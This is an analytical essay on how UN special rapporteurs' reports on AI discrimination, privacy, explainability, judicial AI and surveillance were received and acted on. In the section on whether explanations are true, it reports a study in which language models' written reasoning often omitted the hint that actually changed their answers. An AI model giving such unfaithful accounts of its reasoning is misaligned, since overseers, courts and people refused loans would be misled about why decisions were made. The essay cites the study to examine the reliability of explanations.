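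Achiume does not say who should judge an impact assessment, or what finding should stop a project. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that Robo-debt's income averaging lacked a legal basis, but the scheme went ahead anyway. An agency can ignore an impact assessment in the same way unless an outside body has the power to block the system.

Achiume also wants full reparations for victims, which under UN principles means restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, "satisfaction" (such as an admission of responsibility) and guarantees that the violation will not recur. For the hospital patients, restitution might mean a place in the programme, and the guarantee might be a new prediction target. Compensation would be harder because the researchers could estimate how many more Black patients should have qualified, but not which of them would have avoided a particular hospital stay.

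The report names seven companies that have "an important role to play" in reparations: Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google, Facebook, Tencent and Alibaba. It earlier identifies them as the owners of the most valuable digital platforms, but only Facebook appears in a detailed example of discrimination. The list makes sense as a list of firms that could afford to pay, but Achiume does not provide the evidence needed to make it a list of wrongdoers.

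Like Kaye, she argues that ethics codes cannot replace human rights law. In paragraph 62 she goes further and calls reliance on corporate self-regulation "an abdication of State responsibility". When enough money is at stake, duties to shareholders will tend to outweigh the rights of groups with little buying power, and even well-meaning companies tend to see discrimination as an engineering problem. The health-care case is a partial counterexample, since the manufacturer confirmed the bias and worked on a correction without a court order, though only after outsiders had found the problem.

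### Colour-blind rules and racial data

Achiume tells states to reject a "colour-blind" approach, which ignores race and treats everyone by the same rule. The approach has advantages. A ban on using race is easy to state and fairly easy to check, and it stops officials from scoring people lower because of their ethnicity. Racial categories are also crude, and a system that adjusts scores by race may itself break anti-discrimination law.

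Other data can stand in for race, a problem Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus described in a 2020 *Nature* essay, which is included in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A parole algorithm may leave out ethnicity but use previous offences, which partly reflect biased policing. Designers then have to keep biased data or discard nearly all their data. Achiume adds that a ban on considering race can undermine affirmative action in hiring.

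The hospital study suggests a compromise: a rule that keeps race out of individual decisions but requires its use in testing. Neither the original software nor the corrected version used race, but the researchers could find the bias only because they had patients' self-reported race. Such a rule would preserve most of the appeal of colour-blindness. It would not fully satisfy Achiume, because she also wants states to take special measures for disadvantaged groups.

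Such testing requires racial data, but several European countries restrict its collection. In France, the Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may not be based on ethnic origin or race. Achiume argues that these prohibitions prevent states from meeting their obligations under the Racial Discrimination Convention. But privacy campaigners have good reason to fear ethnic registers. The Nazis used the detailed Dutch population register to find Jews during the German occupation, and Achiume's own account of the Uighurs shows that the danger persists.

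Achiume's safeguards include self-identification, privacy and a role for the communities concerned. These are sensible, but a government that wants to persecute a minority will not respect them. Samples held by independent researchers are safer than a national register. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, kept the patients' records private and published an artificial dataset instead. The EU AI Act similarly lets developers process sensitive data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias.

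Achiume wants "intersectional" analysis, which looks at combinations such as race, gender and disability. Each added category leaves fewer people in the group, which makes them harder to protect because the statistics become less reliable and individuals become easier to identify.

### Governments' replies in July 2020

States and groups of states made 54 statements on the first day of the interactive dialogue, judging by the speakers' list in UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Begins Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur* (2020). The United States, which had left the Council in 2018, was absent. The debate also covered neo-Nazism and Achiume's visits to Qatar and the Netherlands, so many speakers said little about technology.

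*Tackling Racial Discrimination Related to Emerging Digital Technology* (Brusco, 2020) reports that the African Group stressed the responsibility of companies in the global North. The EU asked what the top priority should be, and Achiume chose structural and indirect discrimination. China, speaking for a group of countries, talked about the effect of COVID-19 on minorities. Australia asked for examples of effective co-design with minorities. The *Australian Statement* (Australian Mission to the United Nations, 2020) does not mention robo-debt, although the government had announced weeks earlier that it would refund 721 million dollars.

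Achiume also joined calls for an immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use of surveillance technology until safeguards were in place. Several organisations endorsed the report's recommendations in a joint statement that Amnesty International published.

### Philip Alston and the SyRI judgment

The clearest change in practice came from the work of Philip Alston, then the rapporteur on extreme poverty, before Achiume published her report. In his 2019 report on digital welfare states (A/74/493), Alston warned that governments were using technology to cut welfare budgets and to watch and punish claimants. Achiume built on his report, arguing that digital welfare discriminates by race wherever minorities are disproportionately poor.

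Alston also intervened in a Dutch lawsuit over SyRI, a system that combined government records to flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. Authorities had used it in poor neighbourhoods, and Alston argued in a brief to the court that it singled out the poorest residents for suspicion. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal.

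The court acknowledged a risk of bias against poor people and migrants, but could not test for it because the government kept the risk model secret. It therefore based its ruling on privacy and lack of transparency, and made no finding of racial discrimination. Alston's influence on the ruling is also hard to measure, because campaigners had brought the case in 2018, before he intervened. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader data-sharing law that critics call "Super SyRI".

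### Impact assessments and predictive policing in the EU

The EU AI Act of 2024 comes close to Achiume's demand for compulsory assessments. Before using most kinds of high-risk AI, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effects on fundamental rights and notify a regulator. So must firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027. Achiume also wanted public bodies to be obliged to design the assessment with affected groups, which the Act does not require.

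Since 2 February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. This ban would probably not cover Achiume's main example of predictive policing, PredPol, which Los Angeles police had used to forecast where and when crimes would occur. The ban applies to predictions about individuals.

Like facial recognition bans, these rules should not be credited to Achiume. She praised earlier models, including Canada's rules for automated decisions in government and an April 2020 Council of Europe recommendation.

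### The United States goes the other way

"Disparate impact" liability is the American legal doctrine against indirect discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it as far as the law allows. A patient challenging the health-care algorithm would need a doctrine like this, because nobody has shown that the algorithm's makers meant to discriminate.

The order cannot repeal laws passed by Congress, such as the ban on disparate impact in employment. It also does not change the Racial Discrimination Convention, which covers discriminatory effects. But when the United States ratified the convention in 1994, it declared that people could not enforce the treaty directly in American courts.

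A second order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", issued in July 2025, required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It names "intersectionality" and "systemic racism" as objectionable concepts, and both are central to Achiume's report. The order covers language models that the government buys, so it does not directly affect hospital risk scores.

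### Companies and police facial recognition

Between 8 and 11 June 2020, during the protests over Floyd's murder, three large companies restricted their facial recognition business. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition products, Amazon paused police use of its Rekognition software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a national law regulated it. All three acted before Achiume's report came out.

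Amazon made its pause indefinite in 2021. Microsoft wrote its refusal into its terms of service, and in 2024 extended the restriction to the OpenAI models it hosts. IBM's position proved narrower than it first sounded when the company won a British government contract in 2023 for a biometric system that includes facial matching. Police forces could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, so the three companies' decisions limited the choice of suppliers more than the use of the technology.

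### Later UN reports

Achiume extended her analysis to borders in A/HRC/48/76, which the UN Human Rights Council published in 2021. According to the summary in ACLU's *Racial and Xenophobic discrimination and the use of digital technologies* (2021), agencies can discriminate against migrants and refugees without hostility when they pursue bureaucratic or humanitarian efficiency without safeguards. UN Geneva's *Special Rapporteur on Contemporary Forms of Racism Calls for a Moratorium* (2021) records her call to suspend surveillance technology in immigration enforcement.

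Her successor, Ashwini K.P., returned to AI in 2024 and described how the bias in police records can grow when the software sends officers to heavily patrolled neighbourhoods, where they record more offences. She asked states to make human rights due diligence legally binding, so that companies would have to look for such effects and act on them.

The working group on business and human rights focused more on purchasing in its 2025 report. It asked governments to rule out systems that are incompatible with human rights, including some uses of predictive policing and live facial recognition. In June 2026 the High Commissioner's office called for checks throughout a system's life. Achiume's assessment comes before adoption, when an agency can still refuse to buy, but the software and the people it affects change after purchase. A contract that guarantees continuing access for outside auditors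 would help with both changes, and an agency can demand one without waiting for a new law.

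## The privacy rapporteurs' reports on AI, 2021 and 2023

Joseph Cannataci, a law professor from Malta, became the first rapporteur on privacy in 2015. His final report, dated January 2021, covers both AI and children's privacy. Ana Brian Nougrères, a lawyer from Uruguay, took over later that year and devoted her 2023 report to how organisations should explain AI decisions. Both reports start from personal data. Software that makes decisions about people needs information about them, so rules on handling that information can also limit the decisions.

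### Eight principles and one responsible person

*Artificial intelligence and privacy, and children’s privacy* (Cannataci, 2021) sets out eight principles for anyone who designs, develops or runs an AI system, whether in government or business. Cannataci calls them "mandatory considerations", but he had no power to impose them.

| Principle | What Cannataci asks for |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | An international framework or, until one exists, separate systems for separate countries |
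| Ethical and lawful basis | A proper law, consent, a contract or an overriding legitimate interest, and a fresh assessment before any new use |
| Data fundamentals | Accurate, current data, and no more than the purpose needs |
| Responsibility and oversight | One person or legal entity answerable for each system, and an independent regulator |
| Control | Constant monitoring of results, and the power to stop the system |
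| Transparency and explainability | Public information about the data, the purpose and the basis for decisions |
| Rights of the data subject | Access, correction, objection, complaint, and a human decision on request |
| Safeguards | A risk assessment before deployment, even for a trial |

Naming one responsible person makes it harder for a bank and its software supplier to blame each other. But Cannataci lets an organisation name a legal entity instead of a person, so the rule adds little if a bank names itself.

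The responsible organisation must also be able to stop or change the processing at any time, even in software it has bought. A bank can do this with a scoring program it runs itself. If it rents a large model over the internet, it can stop using the model but usually cannot inspect the training data or prevent the supplier from replacing the model with a new version. Cannataci's requirement of "full control" would rule out much of today's commercial AI unless suppliers agreed to freeze versions and open their records.

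Cannataci's strictest rule is that in "certain areas", such as courts and medicine, AI should only support the humans who make the final decision. The rule probably covers only the most serious fields, because he also wants organisations to disclose whether software makes the final decision, which would be pointless if it never could. He does not list the other fields, so it is unclear whether they include bank lending. Where the rule does not apply, people may ask for a human decision if they have reasonable doubts about the software's.

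### One model for many countries

Cannataci would prefer an international framework to settle who is liable for an AI system that operates across borders. Until one exists, he wants any system that operates in several countries to run as a federation of single-country systems. For example, a bank with customers in Kenya and Uganda would run one system under Kenyan law and another under Ugandan law. Each country's regulator could inspect or stop its own system without affecting customers in the other country.

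This suits loan software that a bank trains on local records, but not a chatbot. A chatbot's developer typically trains one model on text from all over the world and serves it from data centres in a few regions. The developer could put a copy in each country, but every copy would contain what the model had learned from everyone's data. If the training data included a Kenyan's medical history, the Ugandan copy might reveal it.

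Real separation would require a separately trained model for each country. Satterthwaite (2025) reports in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* that only 32 countries host the powerful data centres that developers use for complex AI. Most other countries would have a weaker model or none.

National regulators can also act without a federation. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The company blocked ChatGPT there for about a month, until it had added privacy information and an age check. The block did not remove anyone's data from the model, nor would running a separate Italian copy have done so.

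The International Commission of Jurists (ICJ) welcomed much of Cannataci's report but told the Council that AI regulation needed fewer jurisdictional barriers. A federation would build those barriers into the software. The ICJ also wanted more detail on remedies, including companies' own complaint procedures.

In a report she presented in March 2026, Brian Nougrères addressed a gap in the privacy rules for data that crosses borders. Existing rules mostly cover transfers from an organisation in one country to an organisation in another. When a foreign website collects data directly from its visitors, regulators in the visitors' country have no local sender to pursue. According to CADE's *UN privacy expert warns of legal gaps*, she asked states to extend their privacy laws to foreign collectors and to consider negotiating a treaty.

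Her approach fits cloud services better, because the law protects the person wherever the computer is. Its weakness is enforcement, because a small state can fine a foreign company that has no staff or property there but will struggle to collect the money without help from the company's home country.

### Transparency and explainability

Brian Nougrères (2023), in *Principles of transparency and explainability in the processing of personal data*, distinguishes two duties. Transparency applies to data processing in general, and means that people should know who uses their data, for what purpose, whether AI is involved and what rights they have. Explainability means telling a person affected by a particular decision why the system reached it. For example, a bank that tells applicants it uses software to assess loans should also explain a refusal to the person refused.

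She bases her case for explanations on due process. People need to know the logic behind a decision as well as the data used, because otherwise they cannot tell whether it is wrong or defend themselves against it. The explanation should be clear, simple, complete, truthful and easily understood by the person who asked for it. She also quotes criteria from the writer Ignacio Gavilán, who wants explanations to convince the user, reflect the system's reasoning accurately and fit the individual's circumstances.

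Some of these criteria conflict. For example, a complete account of a complex model will not be simple. An explanation can also be convincing without being true, and a company facing a complaint has a motive to offer such an explanation. Brian Nougrères does not rank the criteria, but she wants people to be able to use explanations as evidence, so accuracy should come first.

She asks states to promote transparency, write explainability into law, promote ethical practices, and teach people enough about AI to demand their rights. Only the request for legislation is specific enough to check whether states have complied, but she does not say which decisions the law should cover or what should happen to a company that refuses to explain them.

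### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's software starts each loan applicant at 800 points, then subtracts 5 for every per cent of income that goes on existing debts and 40 for every late bill in the past two years. The bank lends to anyone with at least 600 points. One applicant spends 30 per cent of her income on debts and has two late bills on record, so she scores 570 and the software refuses her. But one of the bills belonged to the previous tenant of her flat. Without it she would have scored 610 and got the loan.

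In his 2018 report, David Kaye preferred non-technical information about a system's purpose and impact. Under that approach, the applicant would learn that software assesses loans and how it affects people like her, but she would not learn about the mistake.

Under Cannataci's report, the bank would publish its data sources and disclose whether the software makes the final decision, which factors it uses and how much weight each carries, here the 5 and 40 points. The applicant could obtain her own data and result in writing. She would have to do the arithmetic herself to work out that the wrong bill had led to the refusal, but she could then have the bill corrected and ask for a human decision.

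If the bank followed Brian Nougrères's report, it would tell her in plain words that her debts and two late bills had brought her below the minimum score. She would probably spot the mistake at once. But she might not learn that a single bill had made the difference, because Brian Nougrères does not ask for that detail.

The two privacy rapporteurs' views are closer than this comparison suggests. Cannataci also wants information to be intelligible and says publishing algorithms is not enough. Brian Nougrères quotes guidance from Spain's data protection agency and a network of Ibero-American regulators. Both include the weights of the data among the things people should be told, but the network adds that a full explanation of the algorithm is unnecessary.

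Weights are also less useful in complex models. The imaginary bank always subtracts 40 points for a late bill, but in a neural network the effect of a late bill may depend on hundreds of other facts about the applicant, so no single number would describe it.

### Whether explanations are true

A more serious objection is that it may be impossible to explain a complex model faithfully. Cannataci concedes that the inner layers of a neural network hide the criteria it uses, and that checking its logic would be difficult even with access to the algorithm.

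A language model's explanation of its answer may be fluent but omit the real reason. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. A bank that relied on such a model to explain why it refused an application could unknowingly give the applicant a false reason.

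Those models are now old, and banks commonly use much simpler ones to score credit. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones from orderly data such as credit records, and that institutions should use them for high-stakes decisions. This supports what Brian Nougrères said in October 2023 when Syria's delegate asked whether explainability or accuracy mattered more. She replied that they did not conflict, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 21st meeting* (2023). That is too strong as a general claim, and Brian Nougrères's own report quotes a European Commission expert group's warning that making a system easier to explain may reduce its accuracy.

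Cannataci answers the objection by proposing to monitor systems from outside. Staff would compare a system's decisions with its stated purpose, look for results outside the expected range, and intervene when they find them. Software could help, but human judgment would have to dominate, because machines that monitor machines may miss risks nobody foresaw.

Such monitoring works on any model, but depends on stating the right purpose. The American health-care algorithm that Achiume discussed predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so checking it against the purpose of predicting costs would have found nothing wrong. Monitoring also does little for an individual applicant whose record includes somebody else's bill, because the bank's overall results could still look normal.

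But outside testing can help her. The bank can rerun her application with one late bill instead of two and see whether the software approves it. This works however complex the model is, although it does not reveal how the model works inside. Cannataci makes a similar suggestion, which is to put a sealed copy of a finished system online so that outsiders can enter data and see what comes out. With a public copy of loan software, fraudsters would also learn what to lie about, so giving access to auditors instead might be wiser.

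### What states did with the reports

The Council cancelled Cannataci's presentation in March 2021 because he had submitted three of his six country reports too late for the governments concerned to consult them. He presented all his reports, including the one on AI, in July, when the six countries spoke first and Germany and South Korea complained about the delay. He insisted that nothing had been late, since the rapporteurs' code of conduct set no deadlines. Judging by the summary in UN Geneva's *COVID, State Surveillance, Smartphones, Mega Tech-corporations and Artificial Intelligence*, speakers discussed AI only briefly, mainly to warn about biased data and surveillance.

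The debate on Brian Nougrères's report was friendlier, but not much more productive. The EU asked which regulatory tool would work best, and Austria asked how people could opt out of automated processing. China, Russia and the United States talked about spying by other governments. Brian Nougrères advised states to begin with national data protection rules.

In December 2024, the General Assembly took note of both reports in resolution 79/175, *The right to privacy in the digital age*. A preamble paragraph repeats most of a passage from the summary of Brian Nougrères's report, including the demand that people receive information "in a timely, comprehensive, simple and clear manner". Paragraph 13 closely follows her request for education and extends it to companies. The shared wording is good evidence that her report influenced the resolution.

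But the resolution leaves out her most demanding request, that states write explainability into law. It only praises explainability in the preamble and encourages education about it.

People often confuse Cannataci's report with one on AI and privacy (A/HRC/48/31) that Michelle Bachelet, then the High Commissioner, published in September 2021. The Assembly's resolution lists Bachelet's report separately and notes it "with interest", a slightly warmer phrase than it uses for the rapporteurs. Satterthwaite recalls that Bachelet recommended a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law and a moratorium on high-risk systems until safeguards exist. Paragraph 12 of the resolution encourages states to stop using both kinds. Cannataci's AI recommendations contain no general moratorium, so that paragraph is not evidence of his influence.

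In legislation, states mostly influenced the rapporteur, rather than the other way round. Brian Nougrères cites laws from Ecuador, Peru and Uruguay that predate her report. Uruguay's 2008 law lets people ask for the criteria and the program used in an automated evaluation. Ecuador's 2021 law goes further, giving people the right to a reasoned explanation, to information about the data and their source, and to contest the decision. Peru's rules are weaker and mainly require organisations to tell people about automated processing. She also cites a 2021 Colombian law that lets rejected loan applicants demand the objective reasons in writing, which would be more useful to them than anything in the UN resolution.

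### The right to an explanation in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, already entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Brian Nougrères quotes the phrase. Companies and lawyers disagreed about how much information it required until the EU Court of Justice ruled on it in February 2025.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had assessed her creditworthiness automatically. It withheld details of its method as a trade secret, and the dispute continued after an Austrian court found that the firm had not told her enough.

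The Court of Justice held that the firm had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm might meet the requirement by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. In the loan example, the bank could say that it would have approved the application if there had been one fewer late bill. Neither rapporteur clearly asks for this kind of explanation, though it is the most useful thing the applicant could learn.

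A company cannot refuse the request merely by citing trade secrets. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Kaye had suggested similar confidential inspections.

The EU AI Act of 2024 adds a separate right to an explanation for people seriously affected by decisions based on most kinds of high-risk AI, including credit scoring. The organisation making the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that a person makes with the software's help, while the GDPR provision mainly concerns decisions made without real human involvement. The AI Act right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, and it may be of little use until the postponed rules on high-risk systems take effect in December 2027.

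The Court was interpreting a law older than both reports, so its ruling cannot show that states or companies had listened to the rapporteurs. Companies also had little reason to respond to them directly, since neither rapporteur's AI recommendations single out a firm. However, Facebook had earlier sent Cannataci a submission on children's privacy.

### Human judges

Margaret Satterthwaite, the rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, takes up the ban on final decisions in her 2025 report. She argues that the Covenant's right to an independent and impartial tribunal includes a right to a human judge. The Covenant does not state this right, and its drafters in the 1960s had no reason to consider non-human judges. Some of the judges she consulted thought that only a human could respect a criminal defendant's dignity. Others said that AI cannot reason and so cannot give reasoned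 decisions. Their claim about AI's ability has become less convincing, but a better version of the argument, suggested by the hint experiment, is that a court should give the reasons that actually led to its decision, and a model's written reasons may not be those.

Satterthwaite also shows why keeping AI in a supporting role may not be enough. A summary can leave out evidence that would have changed the judge's mind. If judges had to check everything, they would repeat the work the tool was supposed to save. They may also defer to a recommendation because it looks scientific. Better software may make this worse, since people have less reason to check a tool that is usually right.

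Argentina's Prometea system is a good test of the distinction. The public prosecutor's office in Buenos Aires developed it with a university. IRCAI's *Prometea*, an entry in a database of AI projects, lists the system's aims as predicting outcomes and finding urgent cases in large volumes of files. According to AI Justice Atlas' *Argentina*, prosecutors use it for routine tasks, which has raised productivity and shortened trials. Prometea satisfies Cannataci's rule as long as people make the final decisions, but a predicted outcome is the kind of suggestion that Satterthwaite fears will sway them. She does not discuss Prometea, although Derechos Digitales' *Response to call for inputs for the thematic report* (2025), submitted to her, described AI in Argentine and other Latin American courts.

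The case for automation is strongest where courts are overwhelmed. Brazil has more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment. Its Supreme Court's VICTOR system assesses admissibility in seconds, while a person takes 44 minutes on average. Satterthwaite accepts that many people consider such tools worth the risk, but she would not make people with small claims give up a human judge, because a small sum can matter a great deal to a poor litigant. A delay of several years can also matter a great deal to them. An automated first decision, with a human judge for anyone who asks, would be quicker and would resemble the right Cannataci gives to everyone else, but it would protect poor litigants only if asking for one were free and simple.

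Satterthwaite wants judges, not governments, to choose which AI tools courts use. Her concern is partly political. She reports that Chinese courts use AI to monitor judges' decisions, which encourages judges to conform to the model's results.

### Surveillance in 2026

In 2026 the rapporteur on counter-terrorism produced two position papers, which rapporteurs can issue outside the schedule of reports to the Council. One concerns AI in counter-terrorism, which governments use for purposes such as border management and military targeting, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism* (2026). The other, OHCHR's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), dated 19 June, concerns law enforcement and national security.

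Four days later, Gina Romero, the rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, presented a report on digital surveillance (A/HRC/62/45), according to *On the State's Radar* (Ghosh, 2026). It examines the chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activities because someone may be watching. She based the report on a global study that included consultations with activists, journalists and public defenders. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary, *UN Special Rapporteur Report*, people tone down demonstrations, organisations drop sensitive words from their publications, and groups spend money on digital security instead of campaigning. Testimony like this can show how surveillance changes behaviour, but not how many people it affects.

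An explanation would do little to help a woman who stays away from a protest because of the cameras, since no one has made a decision about her that she could ask them to explain. Romero therefore recommends banning certain practices, including mass surveillance, indiscriminate facial recognition and predictive policing. She also wants judges to authorise surveillance in advance.

In her article *The quiet erosion of collective action under digital surveillance*, Romero asks governments and companies to assess the combined effect of surveillance systems over time. A city might approve cameras, phone tracking and social media monitoring one by one, each with an acceptable assessment, and still end up with a population afraid to protest.
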